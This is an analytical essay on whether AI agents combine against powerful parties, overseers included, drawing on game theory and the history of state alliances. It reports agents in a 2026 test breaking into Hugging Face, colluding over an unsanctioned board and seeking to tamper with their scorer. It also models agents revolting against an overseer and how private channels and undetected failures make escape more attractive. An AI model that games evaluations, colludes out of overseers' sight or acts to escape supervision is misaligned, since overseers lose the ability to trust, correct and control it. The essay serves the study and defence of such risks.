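# When AI agents coordinate against the strongest party, including their overseers

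## What it means to coordinate against the strongest party

When one player in a contest is stronger than the rest, the weaker players can sometimes do better by combining against it than by fighting separately. States, firms and political parties have all formed alliances for this reason. AI safety researchers now ask whether AI agents might do the same, partly because the strongest party an AI agent deals with is often the person or system that supervises it. An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, with tools, memory or messages, to pursue a task. It runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, divides this loop into three steps: planning, acting and observing the outcome.

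Suppose three shops sell kettles on the same online marketplace, and each leaves its prices and advertising to an AI agent. The largest shop makes half of all sales and can afford to sell at a loss for months. The other two make a quarter each. A small shop's agent has roughly three options. It can oppose the leader, for example by bidding jointly with the other small shop for the advertising slot at the top of the page, which neither could afford alone. It can join the leader, handling its overflow orders for a commission and not challenging its prices. Or it can stay out, let the other small shop fight the price war, and hope both rivals end up poorer. Opposing fails if the other small shop doesn't pay its half of the bid. Joining makes the shop dependent on a firm that may drop it later, and staying out could leave it to face an even larger leader alone.

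### Balancing, bandwagoning and staying out

A coalition is a group of players who act together for a shared gain, with or without a binding agreement. In international relations, balancing means combining with others against the strongest or most threatening player, bandwagoning means siding with the strongest player, and buck-passing means leaving someone else to do the fighting. Christensen and Snyder used the idea of buck-passing in *Chain gangs and passed bucks* (1990) to help explain European alliances before the two world wars.

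The phrase "strongest or most threatening" obscures a disagreement over whether states balance against power or threat. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that weaker states, if free to choose, join the weaker side because the stronger side threatens them, provided the resulting coalition is strong enough to deter an attack. Stephen Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, argued that states balance against threat, which depends on power but also on distance, offensive capability and perceived intentions. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet the larger coalition formed around the United States. Walt's theory predicts that AI agents will balance less against a powerful overseer if they have no reason to fear its intentions, whereas Waltz's theory treats the overseer's power as more or less the threat itself.

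Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that states balance to avoid losing what they have, but bandwagon mostly to get something they want, and don't need to be under threat to do it. He criticized Walt for examining only states facing a serious external threat, which was bound to make balancing look like the normal response. Experiments on AI agents could easily repeat the mistake. If the leader endangers every weak agent and offers nothing to those who join it, the experimenter will probably find a lot of balancing but learn little about what agents do when they can gain by joining the leader.

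### Three kinds of target

The marketplace contains three possible targets, and "strongest" means something different for each.

A leading rival, such as the large shop, competes with the coalition's members for the same prize. This case is closest to the theory. The textbook example is the three-way duel, in which the two poorer shots may both have reason to aim at the best one.

Sellers who collude against their customers are less clearly coordinating against the strongest party. If all three shops' agents raise prices together, their customers pay more. Customers as a group are strong while the shops compete, because they can buy elsewhere, but each customer is weaker than any of the shops, and the largest shop belongs to the coalition. A price cartel therefore shows that agents can coordinate for gain, but it is poor evidence that weak agents tend to combine against strong ones.

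The remaining target is an overseer, a person or AI that can watch, correct, retrain or shut down an agent. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for; here, each shop is the principal of its own pricing agent. A monitor is a person or AI that checks agents' conduct and reports it to the principal, and it may have no other power. One party can hold several of these roles. A shop that can switch off its agent is both principal and overseer. The marketplace operator is an overseer if it can suspend a seller's agent, though it is no agent's principal.

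An overseer is the strongest party in the sense that it can rewrite or deactivate the agent itself. A rival shop can't do that, though it can take the agent's customers. For example, after agents under test at OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company deactivated the main model involved and restricted even its own researchers' access to it.

In other respects an overseer may be quite weak. Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor that agents act faster, and at greater scale, than human reviewers can meaningfully examine. Reviewers then tend to trust the system too much or approve repeated requests without reading them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of AI tokens to analyse roughly a week of activity, according to the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and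 collaboration* (2026). People who can't read everything hand much of the reading to AI monitors, so agents that could never resist the overseer directly can evade oversight if the monitor doesn't report them. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that many promising safety methods depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other. One example is adversarial training, which trains a model on attempts to make it fail.

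Bandwagoning, which people usually view negatively, can be what designers want from an AI agent. A monitor that reports a misbehaving agent, for example, is siding with the strongest party, as its designers intended.

### What counts as collusion

Researchers disagree about what turns coordination into collusion. Hammond and colleagues use the word for unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly applies it to agents that cooperate "in an undesired manner". One objection is that these definitions don't specify who must find the cooperation unwanted. The large shop would rather the two small ones didn't bid jointly for advertising, but shoppers might be glad if they did.

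A rival view holds that coordination must be secret to count as collusion. Two papers from July 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), define collusion in nearly the same words, as secret coordination that departs from the system designer's rules and benefits the colluding parties at the expense of others. The requirement has a decent practical basis, since as long as overseers can shut agents down, most coordination against them would have to stay hidden to succeed. But it fits the Hugging Face case badly. Its agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, yet Greenblatt (2026), in the summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Secrecy also isn't enough to make coordination collusion, since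 few people would use that word for a monitor and a human auditor secretly watching a suspect agent.

A third approach drops both secrecy and intent and keeps only the harm. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, set out a definition of this kind by Foxabbott and colleagues (2023). Take a group of at least two colluders, C, a separate group of victims, V, and two ways for everyone to play, π and π′. Write U for a player's expected payoff. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

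- U(π′) > U(π) for every player in C, and
- U(π′) < U(π) for every player in V.

It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could gain by changing only its own conduct.

Rose and colleagues object that the payoff test requires a known payoff for every agent, when it isn't clear that language models have coherent preferences. The victim may also be outside the game, as Hugging Face was. Looking only at harm is a problem too when a monitor reports a cheating agent to an auditor. The monitor and the auditor both get what they want and the cheating agent is worse off, so by the payoff test they have colluded against it.

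The missing element seems to be what the agents owe, and to whom. From here on, collusion means coordination among agents at the expense of a party they are supposed to serve or compete for. The monitor owes the auditor a report and owes the cheat nothing, so agreeing to stay silent is collusion, while reporting is not. Shops are supposed to compete for customers, so a joint price rise is also collusion. The two small shops' joint advertising bid balances against a leading rival, but it is collusion only if it also cheats the customers or betrays the shop owners. Under this definition, agents can collude without meaning any harm. Reid and colleagues similarly use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like intent.

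Collusion is explicit when the agents communicate about it, and tacit when they arrive at it without an agreement, by observing and responding to each other's actions. In Reid and colleagues' pricing example, each seller's agent observes that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises. Over many adjustments, prices settle well above the competitive level, yet an inspector who read every message between the sellers would find no evidence of collusion.

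The line between explicit and tacit collusion can blur. Agents may use ordinary actions to build a private channel, a means of communication that other agents or the overseer cannot read. If a shop's prices end in 7 whenever its agent is about to raise them, and the other agents have learned this, the price also signals the coming increase. Hammond and colleagues expect the distinction to break down in places because AI agents may communicate in forms very different from ours.

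### Four explanations for the same conduct

If several agents act together and a stronger party loses as a result, there are at least four possible explanations. An observer who sees only the outcome can't distinguish between them, but a controlled experiment could, at least in principle, by changing one factor and holding the rest constant.

| Explanation | Why the agents act alike or together | What to change | What should happen if the explanation is right |
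|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing against power | The target is the strongest or most threatening player | Make a different player the strongest | The agents turn on the new leader |
| Ordinary profit-seeking | Acting together pays | Remove the gain, but leave the target as strong as before | The coordination stops |
| Fellow feeling between AIs | The agents favour other AIs as such | Put a person in the partner's place, with the same payoffs | The agents help their partner less |
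| Correlated behaviour | The agents share a model, training or surroundings | Block all messages and hide each agent's actions from the others | The agents go on acting alike |

Power and profit are probably the hardest motives to tell apart, because in a race with one winner, an agent often gains most by holding back the leader. The test can separate them only where attacking the leader gains an agent no more than attacking someone weaker. Agents' written reasoning helps a little. Greenblatt reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the Hugging Face attack was to learn how their evaluation's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it or tamper with it. That looks like breaking the overseer's rules to get a higher score, rather than acting against the overseer because of its power.

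Agents with fellow feeling should help each other even when they lose something by doing so. Some agents in the same incident deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the group, but this is weaker evidence of fellow feeling than it seems. Many agents believed that having seen an improperly obtained answer already disqualified them, and an agent that expects to fail anyway gives up very little. Training is another, more mundane explanation. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports OpenAI's view that training agents to work as subagents, under the direction of another AI, played an important role in making them defer to other agents. An experimenter could distinguish this habit of taking direction from loyalty to AIs by having a person give the directions. Agents should still defer if they are acting out of habit, but not if they are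 acting out of loyalty to AIs.

Correlated behaviour needs no relationship between the agents. If every shop runs the same model with the same instructions, all of them may raise prices on the same morning because each copy reads the same news in the same way. To exclude such cases, Rose and colleagues' strict definition of collusion requires, for each agent, some communication without which it would not have taken the harmful action. They count watching another agent's past actions as communication, so tacit collusion can qualify. Applying this definition means rerunning events with the communication removed, which nobody can do for most real incidents. In their own work they therefore use a weaker criterion, under which agents collude if they communicated and then took harmful actions. That criterion also includes agents that would have done the same thing without communicating.

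Cutting every channel gives the wrong answer in one case. An agent that knows its counterpart is a near-copy might reason that the two will choose alike, so if it cooperates, the other will too. Philosophers and game theorists described this reasoning in the 1970s, and Douglas Hofstadter named it superrationality in 1983, as Hammond and colleagues note. Agents reasoning this way would be coordinating deliberately without any contact, and the blocked-channel test would misclassify their behavior as correlation. A better check is to tell each agent, truthfully or not, that its counterpart runs on an unrelated model. Superrational cooperation should then stop, while plain correlation should persist because it never depended on what the agent believed about its counterpart.

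These tests mean little if the experimenter told the agents to behave that way. In the most aggressive condition of *Colosseum* (2026), a set-up for auditing collusion, the instructions tell agents that they belong to a secret coalition and should mislead the agents outside it. Results from that condition can show how well agents collude when told to, which is useful for building defences, but not whether the same agents would form a coalition without being told to, or which of the four explanations would apply if they did.

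## Game theory: when weaker players combine

Game theory studies why agents might combine without being told to. It assumes that each player cares only about its own payoff, and works out when acting against the strongest player would increase that payoff. Often it would, even if the players never speak to each other, but fairly small changes to the rules can reverse this result.

### The three-way duel

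In a three-way duel, or truel, suppose A always hits, B hits 80% of the time and C hits 50% of the time. On each turn, a randomly chosen survivor fires at an opponent of their choice. The last one standing wins.

When two players are left, each is equally likely to fire next, so their chances of winning are proportional to their hit rates. C beats B with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) = 0.385, but beats A with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.333. C would therefore rather face B, and should aim at A while all three are alive. B also has better odds against C than against A, so B aims at A too. A would rather face C, so it aims at B.

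Nobody aims at C. On any turn, A gets hit with probability (0.8 + 0.5)/3 and B with probability 1/3. Misses leave the game where it was, so only the ratio between these two numbers matters. A goes out first with probability 1.3/2.3, and B with probability 1/2.3. Then:

- A wins if B goes out first and A beats C: (1/2.3) × (1/1.5) = 0.290.
- B wins if A goes out first and B beats C: (1.3/2.3) × (0.8/1.3) = 0.348.
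- C wins by beating whichever of them is left: (1.3/2.3) × (0.5/1.3) + (1/2.3) × (0.5/1.5) = 0.362.

Toral and Amengual's *Distribution of winners in truel games* shows that if all players pick targets at random instead, each player's chance of winning is its hit rate divided by the sum of all the players' hit rates.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of winning, random targets | 0.435 | 0.348 | 0.217 |
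| Chance of winning, everyone aims at the strongest opponent | 0.290 | 0.348 | 0.362 |

C, the worst shot, is now the most likely to win, and A, the best shot, is the least likely. B's chance is unchanged, so C's chance rises by as much as A's falls.

B and C can produce this result without an agreement. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral rule out pacts and list the outcomes for all eight combinations of targets. In their list, each player does better by aiming at the stronger opponent whatever the other two do, so B and C don't have to trust each other or even guess each other's plans. Each will turn on the other as soon as A is gone, though someone watching them both fire at A might infer an alliance.

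Allowing agreements could help A. If C aimed at B instead, A's chance would rise from 0.290 to 0.435, while C's would fall only from 0.362 to 0.351. If the prize were money, A could get C to switch targets by paying it a little over 1% of the prize. But the switch would lower B's chance by 0.134, so B also has a reason to bid for C's help. A's gain equals B's and C's combined losses, so neither bidder can reliably outbid the other, and C could end up with almost half the prize whichever bid it accepted. The prediction that the weak turn on the strong is therefore much less secure once players can make deals.

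Even without deals, A can still be the most likely winner. If A never misses, A is the favourite under Toral and Amengual's formulas whenever C's hit rate c is below 0.414 and B's is below 1/(1 + c). With hit rates of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, A, B and C have winning chances of 0.405, 0.316 and 0.279, even though B and C both fire at A. These conditions cover about 52% of the possible pairs of hit rates for B and C. When Toral and Amengual imagined a tournament among players with randomly drawn hit rates, the best shots still won most often.

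The strongest player also does better if it converts the players it beats instead of removing them. Amengual and Toral describe a version in which the three players hold different opinions and a "hit" converts an opponent to the attacker's opinion. With the same hit rates as before, A's opinion wins 38.6% of the time, B's 37.8% and C's 23.4%.

The strongest player does worse as more players join. Amengual and Toral simulated larger contests in which each player fires at the most accurate surviving opponent. With four players, the best shots are the most likely to be eliminated first, and players with a hit rate of about 0.45 win most often. In simulations with up to 50 players, the hit rate that won most often fell further as the number of players grew. However, Amengual and Toral assumed this targeting rule for the larger contests and did not prove that it remains each player's best choice.

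The order of fire matters too. Toral and Amengual find that when the players fire in a fixed sequence, worst shot first, C may do best by missing on purpose. With hit rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 for A, B and C, C wins about 54% of the time by firing into the air, compared with 33% by aiming at A. Killing A would give B the next shot, with C as the only possible target. By missing, C lets B deal with A and then gets the first shot at whoever survives. This is buck-passing, since C agrees that A is the main danger but leaves the fighting to B. *Quantum two and three person duels* points out that in the classical game, if all three are perfect shots and the rounds are unlimited, nobody wants to be the first to remove an opponent.

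### Choosing partners

Players in a truel choose targets, and in the 1950s and 1960s several social scientists studied the related question of who chooses whom as a partner. One of them, the sociologist Theodore Caplow, studied groups of three, or triads. Shenoy's *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (1978) sets out Caplow's assumptions: members want to control as many of the others as possible, a stronger member can control a weaker one, and allies add their strengths together.

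Suppose players A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 2. If B joins A, the pair can dominate C, but A will dominate B inside the pair. If B joins C, the two are equals and together outweigh A. Caplow therefore expected B and C to combine. With strengths of 4, 3 and 2, both A and B would like to ally with C, whom either could control, and B does not want to be A's junior partner. Caplow predicted AC or BC without saying which. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A outweighs B and C together, so they gain nothing by combining, and A does not need an ally.

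Caplow's theory sometimes predicts bandwagoning. If A has a strength of 2 and B and C each have 1, B and C together can only tie with A. They can block A but not control the situation, so Caplow expected one of them to join A. The three kettle shops' sales are in these proportions, so if sales are a fair measure of strength, the theory favours a deal between a small shop and the leader over the joint advertising bid.

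The political scientist William Riker focused more on the size of the prize than on control inside the coalition. He argued in 1962 that when one side's gain is the other side's loss, players will form a coalition just large enough to win. Suppose five equal players compete for a prize of 1, and any three can take it. Three winners who split it equally get a third each, while a fourth member would cut each share to a quarter and add nothing. A coalition that would lose if any member left is called a minimal winning coalition. Riker's argument rules out larger coalitions but often leaves several possible ones. If three players have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and a majority of the total strength wins, every pair is a minimal winning coalition, and two of the three pairs include the strongest player.

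The sociologist William Gamson chose between them by assuming that players expect shares of the prize in proportion to the strength they bring. In the same triad, C would get 2/6 of the prize with A but 2/5 with B. B would get 3/7 with A and 3/5 with C. B and C each get the most by joining the other, so they combine and leave out A, who would expect a larger share.

Le Breton, Ortuño-Ortin and Weber (2007) prove in *Gamson's law and hedonic games* that when coalition members divide the payoff in proportion to their strength, the coalition that lasts is the winning coalition with the least total strength. If there are three players of different strengths and none has a majority alone, this is always the two weakest. With more players, it can include the strongest. In the paper's example, the players have strengths of 0.40, 0.30, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.07. The winning coalition with the least total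 strength is the strongest player and the fourth-strongest, who together have 0.51, so the second-strongest player is left out.

Gamson's players seek the largest share they can get, and allying with the strongest player often leaves them a smaller one. This motive would be hard to distinguish from balancing in an experiment with three agents, because both lead the two weakest to combine. Five agents with strengths like these would be more informative, since balancers should still combine against the strongest, while players seeking the largest share might not.

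### Which coalitions last

Game theorists have several tests of whether a set of groups will hold together. A division of players into groups is Nash-stable if no single player would rather join another existing group or be on its own. It is core-stable, or "in the core", if no set of players could all be strictly better off by breaking away together.

Neither test implies the other. Suppose a project needs three people, and anyone who starts it with fewer wastes their effort. If everyone is working alone, nobody gains by moving alone, so the arrangement is Nash-stable. But three of them could gain by moving together, so it isn't core-stable. The reverse can happen when a weak player wants to join a strong one who would rather be alone. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives an example in which the strong agent gets 0.85 alone, the weak agent gets 0.25 alone,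 and each gets about 0.32 if they share a group. Staying apart is core-stable because the strong agent would refuse to merge. It isn't Nash-stable, because under that test the weak agent can join without the strong agent's consent. Merging isn't Nash-stable either, because the strong agent would leave.

Sometimes no coalition is in the core. Suppose three equal players divide a prize by majority vote. If A and B agree to split it evenly, C can offer B 60% and keep 40%. A can then offer C half, and so on without end. Le Breton and colleagues show that fixed rules for sharing don't always prevent this. In their example, three players have different mixes of three kinds of strength, and each kind earns a third of the prize. The first player prefers the second as a partner, the second prefers the third, and the third prefers the first. Each player gets 50.043% of the prize with the preferred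 partner and 49.957% with the other, so in every pair, one player can gain by leaving for the third.

### Stability among language-model agents

These results assume that players compare their options without error. Guo and colleagues adapted the theory to language models, which make mistakes and may answer the same question differently when asked twice. In their model, each agent has scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group's value is the average of its highest scores in each skill, minus a penalty for coordination that grows with the group's size. Members share this value equally.

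They call an agent ε-rational if it reliably prefers whichever of two groups gives it the larger share when the shares differ by more than ε. If the difference is smaller, it may prefer the worse group. They estimated ε at about 0.15 for GPT-4, 0.14 for Claude 3 and 0.22 for Llama 3.

The first guarantee is that a Nash-stable division exists and that agents moving one at a time will reach it. It holds if ε is less than half the smallest gap between an agent's possible shares, a more capable member never makes a group worth less, and any move that helps the mover also raises the total value of all the groups. The smallest gap in the test was about 0.08, so ε would have to be below about 0.04, and it was well above that for all three models.

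The second guarantee replaces accuracy with consistency, the chance that an agent repeats its preference when asked again. Consistency can be enough because an agent that always makes the same mistake doesn't keep changing its choice. Guo and colleagues multiply the chance that every decision is consistent by the chance that consistent agents settle down. With consistency of 0.86 on five close decisions and 0.98 on ten easy ones, and assuming the decisions are independent, the result is 0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90, or about 0.35. The 0.90 chance of settling down comes from the experiment. Their theory guarantees only about 0.38, which would lower the bound to roughly 0.15.

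Six agents, two from each model, went through 2,400 rounds of group formation. A structured prompt instructed them to compare skills, gaps, likely performance and coordination costs before deciding whether to move. With this prompt, 73.2% of the runs ended Nash-stable, compared with 58.4% under ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 41.8% when agents simply stated a preference. The structured prompt's rate fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

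It's not clear what these percentages measure. Guo and colleagues judged stability by asking the models whether they wanted to move. By the paper's formula and published skill scores, each agent is worth between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and at most 0.19 in any pair, so every agent should have left its group. Yet the groups had about two members on average. The runs counted as stable therefore show that the models stuck to their stated preferences, not that they found the groups that served them best.

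The same 73.2% appears in the first author's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), but there it summarises tests with 4, 8 and 16 agents. The thesis also gives a different guarantee, that the probability of stability is at least 1 − nε − η, where n is the number of agents and η is the chance that they fail to look far enough ahead. With the thesis's ε of 0.157 for GPT-4, this bound falls below zero at seven agents, so it guarantees nothing.

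The models date from 2024, and Guo and colleagues expect newer, more consistent ones to form more stable groups. That seems plausible, but it would be little evidence about whether agents combine against the strongest, because the groups in this experiment don't compete and there is no leader to oppose.

### Why coalitions fail

Weak players often fail to stop the leader even when they share an interest in doing so. One reason is free-riding. Suppose either of two small shops could end a large shop's price war by complaining to the marketplace operator. A complaint costs 3, and ending the war is worth 5 to each small shop, whoever complains. Each would rather the other did it. In the symmetric equilibrium, each complains with probability 0.4, because the sure gain of 2 from complaining then equals the expected gain from staying silent, a 40% chance of 5. There is a 36% chance that neither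 complains. The problem shrinks if a coalition can keep its winnings from outsiders, as Riker's and Gamson's coalitions do.

Another reason is fear of the next-strongest member. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies groups in which any coalition with more than half the total power can eliminate everyone else. The survivors share the prize in proportion to their power, unless some of them carry out another purge first. Members cannot make binding promises, and those eliminated cannot return.

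A pair with unequal power can't last under these rules, because the stronger player will expel the weaker. A group of three with powers 3, 4 and 5 can last, because the presence of a third player protects each of the weaker two. The 3 and the 4 have enough combined power to expel the 5, and Riker's principle would suggest that they do so. But the 3 refuses, because it knows the 4 would expel it next.

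If a player with power 10 joins players with powers 3, 4 and 5, any trio that includes the 10 is unsafe for its other two members, because their combined power is at most 9. The trio of 3, 4 and 5 is safe, and its total of 12 is enough to win, so it forms and eliminates the strongest player. If the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10 instead, the three weaker players could defeat the 10, but the 7 would then overpower the 2 and the 4. The only safe trio is 4, 7 and 10, so the strongest player survives and the weakest is eliminated.

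In both cases the weaker players could win by combining, but only one of the groups has a dominant member. If these examples are a guide, a powerful player has more to fear from several rivals similar in strength to one another than from a group with one dominant member.

Enforceable promises would change these outcomes. If the 4 could bind itself not to attack the 3 afterwards, the two could expel the 5 and share the prize. The deal in the truel, where A pays C to aim at B, has the same enforcement problem. Once B is gone, A has no reason to pay, so C should probably ask for the money in advance.

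### A revolt against an overseer

An overseer can punish a failed coalition, so joining one is risky even for agents who trust each other's motives. The following game and its numbers are invented for illustration. Five AI agents work under one overseer. Each decides, without talking to the others, whether to join an attempt to escape supervision. Each agent who joins gains 1 if at least three join in total, and loses 4 otherwise. An agent who stays out gets 0.

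An agent that thinks the attempt will succeed with probability s, if it joins, expects s − 4(1 − s). This is positive only if s is more than 0.8. For the attempt to succeed, at least two of the other four must join. If each of them joins independently with probability q, then

s = 1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³,

which passes 0.8 when q is about 0.58. An agent should therefore join only if it thinks each of the others is more likely than not to do the same.

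The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which no agent joins the revolt and one in which every agent does. The first is Nash-stable but not core-stable, because any three agents would gain by joining together. The agents stay loyal because they doubt that the others will join, and a single message that they all believed could remove that doubt. Private channels therefore matter a great deal to an overseer. If agents who stayed out also received a payoff of 1 from a successful revolt, the chance to free-ride would make them more cautious about joining, and the required q would rise from 0.58 to about 0.74.

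The overseer can change the penalty, or it can change how many agents an attempt needs, for example by splitting up access so that no three agents control enough of the system.

| Agents needed | Loss if the attempt fails | Chance of success required | Chance that each other agent must join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 80% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 9 | 90% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 19 | 95% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 80% | 0.79 |
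| 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.95 |

Requiring one more agent for a revolt to succeed deters the attempt more than making the penalty nearly five times larger. Penalties also deter less when failed attempts go undetected. If half go unnoticed, a penalty of 4 becomes an expected loss of 2, and the required q drops to about 0.49. No finite penalty eliminates the equilibrium in which everyone joins, because a penalty for failure doesn't affect agents who are certain of success. A reward for staying loyal can eliminate that equilibrium if it exceeds the payoff of 1 from a successful revolt.

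All of this assumes the agents choose independently, which is doubtful if they are copies of one model. Suppose all five make the same choice with probability r and otherwise choose independently. The effect of this correlation depends on how the agents reason.

A superrational agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copies will do. If it joins, all the others join too with probability r, so its chance of success is r + (1 − r)s. If r is 0.5, the required q falls from 0.58 to about 0.44. If r is above 0.8, the agent should join no matter how reluctant it thought the others were.

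An agent that treats the others' choices as unaffected by its own reaches the opposite conclusion. Four copies may well all stay out together, which four independent agents are unlikely to do. With r at 0.5, this agent needs q to be about 0.69, so correlation makes it more cautious.

Correlation between agents is dangerous for the overseer even if the agents do no strategic reasoning. Suppose each agent joins one time in ten, perhaps because it misreads an instruction. If the five are independent, three or more will join together less than 1% of the time. If they always choose alike, all five will join 10% of the time. In that case, raising the number needed from three to five, the strongest deterrent in the table, would achieve nothing. It would work again if the overseer replaced some of the copies with agents whose mistakes were unrelated.

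## The human record: states, small groups and laboratory coalitions

Game theory alone can't settle how often weak players combine against a strong one, because small changes in a game's rules reverse the answer. Human history provides many real cases. States have the longest record, and most arguments about it start from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979).

### Power, threat and profit

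Waltz assumed only that states want to survive and that no higher authority protects them. When one state pulls ahead, the others have reason to build up their own strength, which Waltz called internal balancing, or to find allies, which he called external balancing. Internal balancing includes copying the leader's weapons and institutions. A balance of power can form without any state wanting one, just as a market price can form without any firm aiming at it. Waltz thought this pattern held in every period. Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019) quotes his comparison: "nature abhors a vacuum, so international politics abhors unbalanced power."

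The argument implies that states will try to stop a leader from dominating them, and that no leader will dominate for long. Either prediction can be wrong while the other is right. States might try to stop a leader and fail, or a leader might collapse in a civil war that its rivals had nothing to do with.

Walt's rival theory, that states balance against threats, rests on narrower evidence. *The origins of alliances* (Walt, 1987) studies the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, where governments often had more to fear from a neighbour than from either superpower. Many sought a superpower's help against the neighbour, which Walt counts as balancing. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) instead classifies a state as bandwagoning if it sides with the potential master of the whole system to deal with a local rival. If one small kettle shop joined the large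 one to survive a price war with the other small shop, Walt could count it as balancing, but Kaufman and colleagues would not. Any figure for how often players balance therefore depends heavily on the definition.

The start of the Second World War illustrates Schweller's point that states also join the stronger side for gain. In 1939 the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany and took eastern Poland. In June 1940 Italy declared war on France, which was already close to defeat. Fear of Germany may explain part of the Soviet decision, but Italy mostly hoped for territory. Schweller compared states that join for gain to jackals, which follow a stronger predator for a share of the kill.

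### State systems outside Europe

Waltz drew his theory mainly from Europe, where one attempt at lasting domination after another had failed. To test whether it holds elsewhere, Kaufman and colleagues assembled eight case studies from outside modern Europe, including Assyria, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They counted conduct as balancing only if it was meant to check a state that might come to dominate the whole system.

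In case after case, one state ended up dominant. The book's wider survey covers more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. According to Oxford University Press's summary, balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and most systems moved towards dominance by a single power. Waltz's prediction about results is therefore often wrong outside Europe. His prediction about conduct could still be right if states tried to balance against the strongest power but other factors defeated their efforts.

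Ancient China is an example of states trying and failing to unite against the strongest. By the third century BCE, Qin was the most powerful of seven large states. The other six formed several alliances against it, none of which lasted. Qin made separate deals with some of them while it fought others, and between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered all six. Qi, the farthest away, stayed out while the rest fell, and according to early Chinese histories, Qin had bribed Qi's chief minister. China later split into rival states several times, but a single empire kept returning. Oxford University Press therefore overstates the result when it describes the unity as permanent.

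Kaufman and colleagues treat Qin's tactics as an example of a general pattern, in which whatever makes a coalition hard to build also gives the leader a way to break it up. A leader can pay some states to stay out. It can also benefit from genuine confusion about who the threat is, because an alliance against the old leader may clear the way for a new one. States also struggle to balance internally, because the reforms that would strengthen them usually hurt powerful people inside them, who resist.

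Conquest can also make a leader harder to stop, because an empire that governs its conquests well can tax and recruit from them. Similarly, the strongest player in a truel does better when a hit converts an opponent instead of removing one. In Europe, by contrast, Russia and later the United States entered the system from its edges and helped maintain the balance by opposing rising powers at its centre.

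### Land powers and sea powers

Even within the European record, states balanced against some leaders much more than others. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compared coalitions over the last five centuries in the European system, where the leaders were land powers, and the global maritime system, where they were sea powers. Coalitions against a dominant power were frequent in Europe and much rarer at sea.

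An earlier paper narrows the European finding. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) found that states systematically formed balancing coalitions against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading states.

At sea, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller when power was more concentrated. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than other great powers' territory. The pattern fits Walt's theory, because a navy threatens a neighbour's independence less than an army on its border does. It fits Schweller's about as well, since a rich trading power has something to offer its allies, and coalition counts can't separate the two explanations.

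Even where few coalitions formed, states may have reacted in other ways. In a dissertation on the naval balance of power in early modern Europe, Janzekovic points out that people at the time measured sea power, and traces how states responded as their rivals' navies grew or shrank. Some of that response would have been internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own forces, and a count of alliances misses it.

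### The United States after 1991

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the United States without a rival of comparable strength. Waltz's theory implied that other major powers would combine against the United States, but they did not form a military alliance against it.

Waltz thought the coalition was merely late, and argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that the theory could predict a new balance but not when it would arrive. This is reasonable for a slow process, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because any period without a coalition might be too short for one to form.

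Layne's *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) conceded that no new great power had yet balanced against the United States militarily, but argued that states were balancing by other means. Soft balancing uses diplomacy, international institutions and law to constrain the leader. In economic prebalancing, Layne's term, a state first closes the economic and technological gap and puts off an arms build-up that would be dangerous to start too early. Both are hard to tell apart from normal policy, because nearly every government tries to make its country richer and even friendly governments often quarrel. Kaufman and colleagues cite critics who regard soft balancing as ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name. Showing that a policy is balancing would require evidence that a government chose it because of American power and would have dropped it if that power had faded.

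Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued instead that the United States was too far ahead. Past some threshold, they held, a leader's strength discourages opposition because no feasible coalition could match it. In a 2011 symposium on their book *World Out of Balance*, the political scientist Erik Voeten accepted that there was little evidence of powerful states trying to overthrow American dominance. Together with Levy and Thompson's finding that Europe's weaker leaders provoked no systematic balancing, this suggests that coalitions are most likely against a leader strong enough to alarm the others but weak enough to stop. A single modern case is a weak test of the upper threshold, though, and American restraint or the benefits of American alliances could also explain why there was so little opposition.

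Some of the older cases suggest that restraint helps a leading state stay dominant. China's emperors mostly didn't try to conquer Korea, Vietnam or Japan, and instead gave them gifts in return for tribute. A work published by Oxford University Press concludes from such cases that dominance lasts when the leader has some legitimacy, supports common institutions and avoids overreaching.

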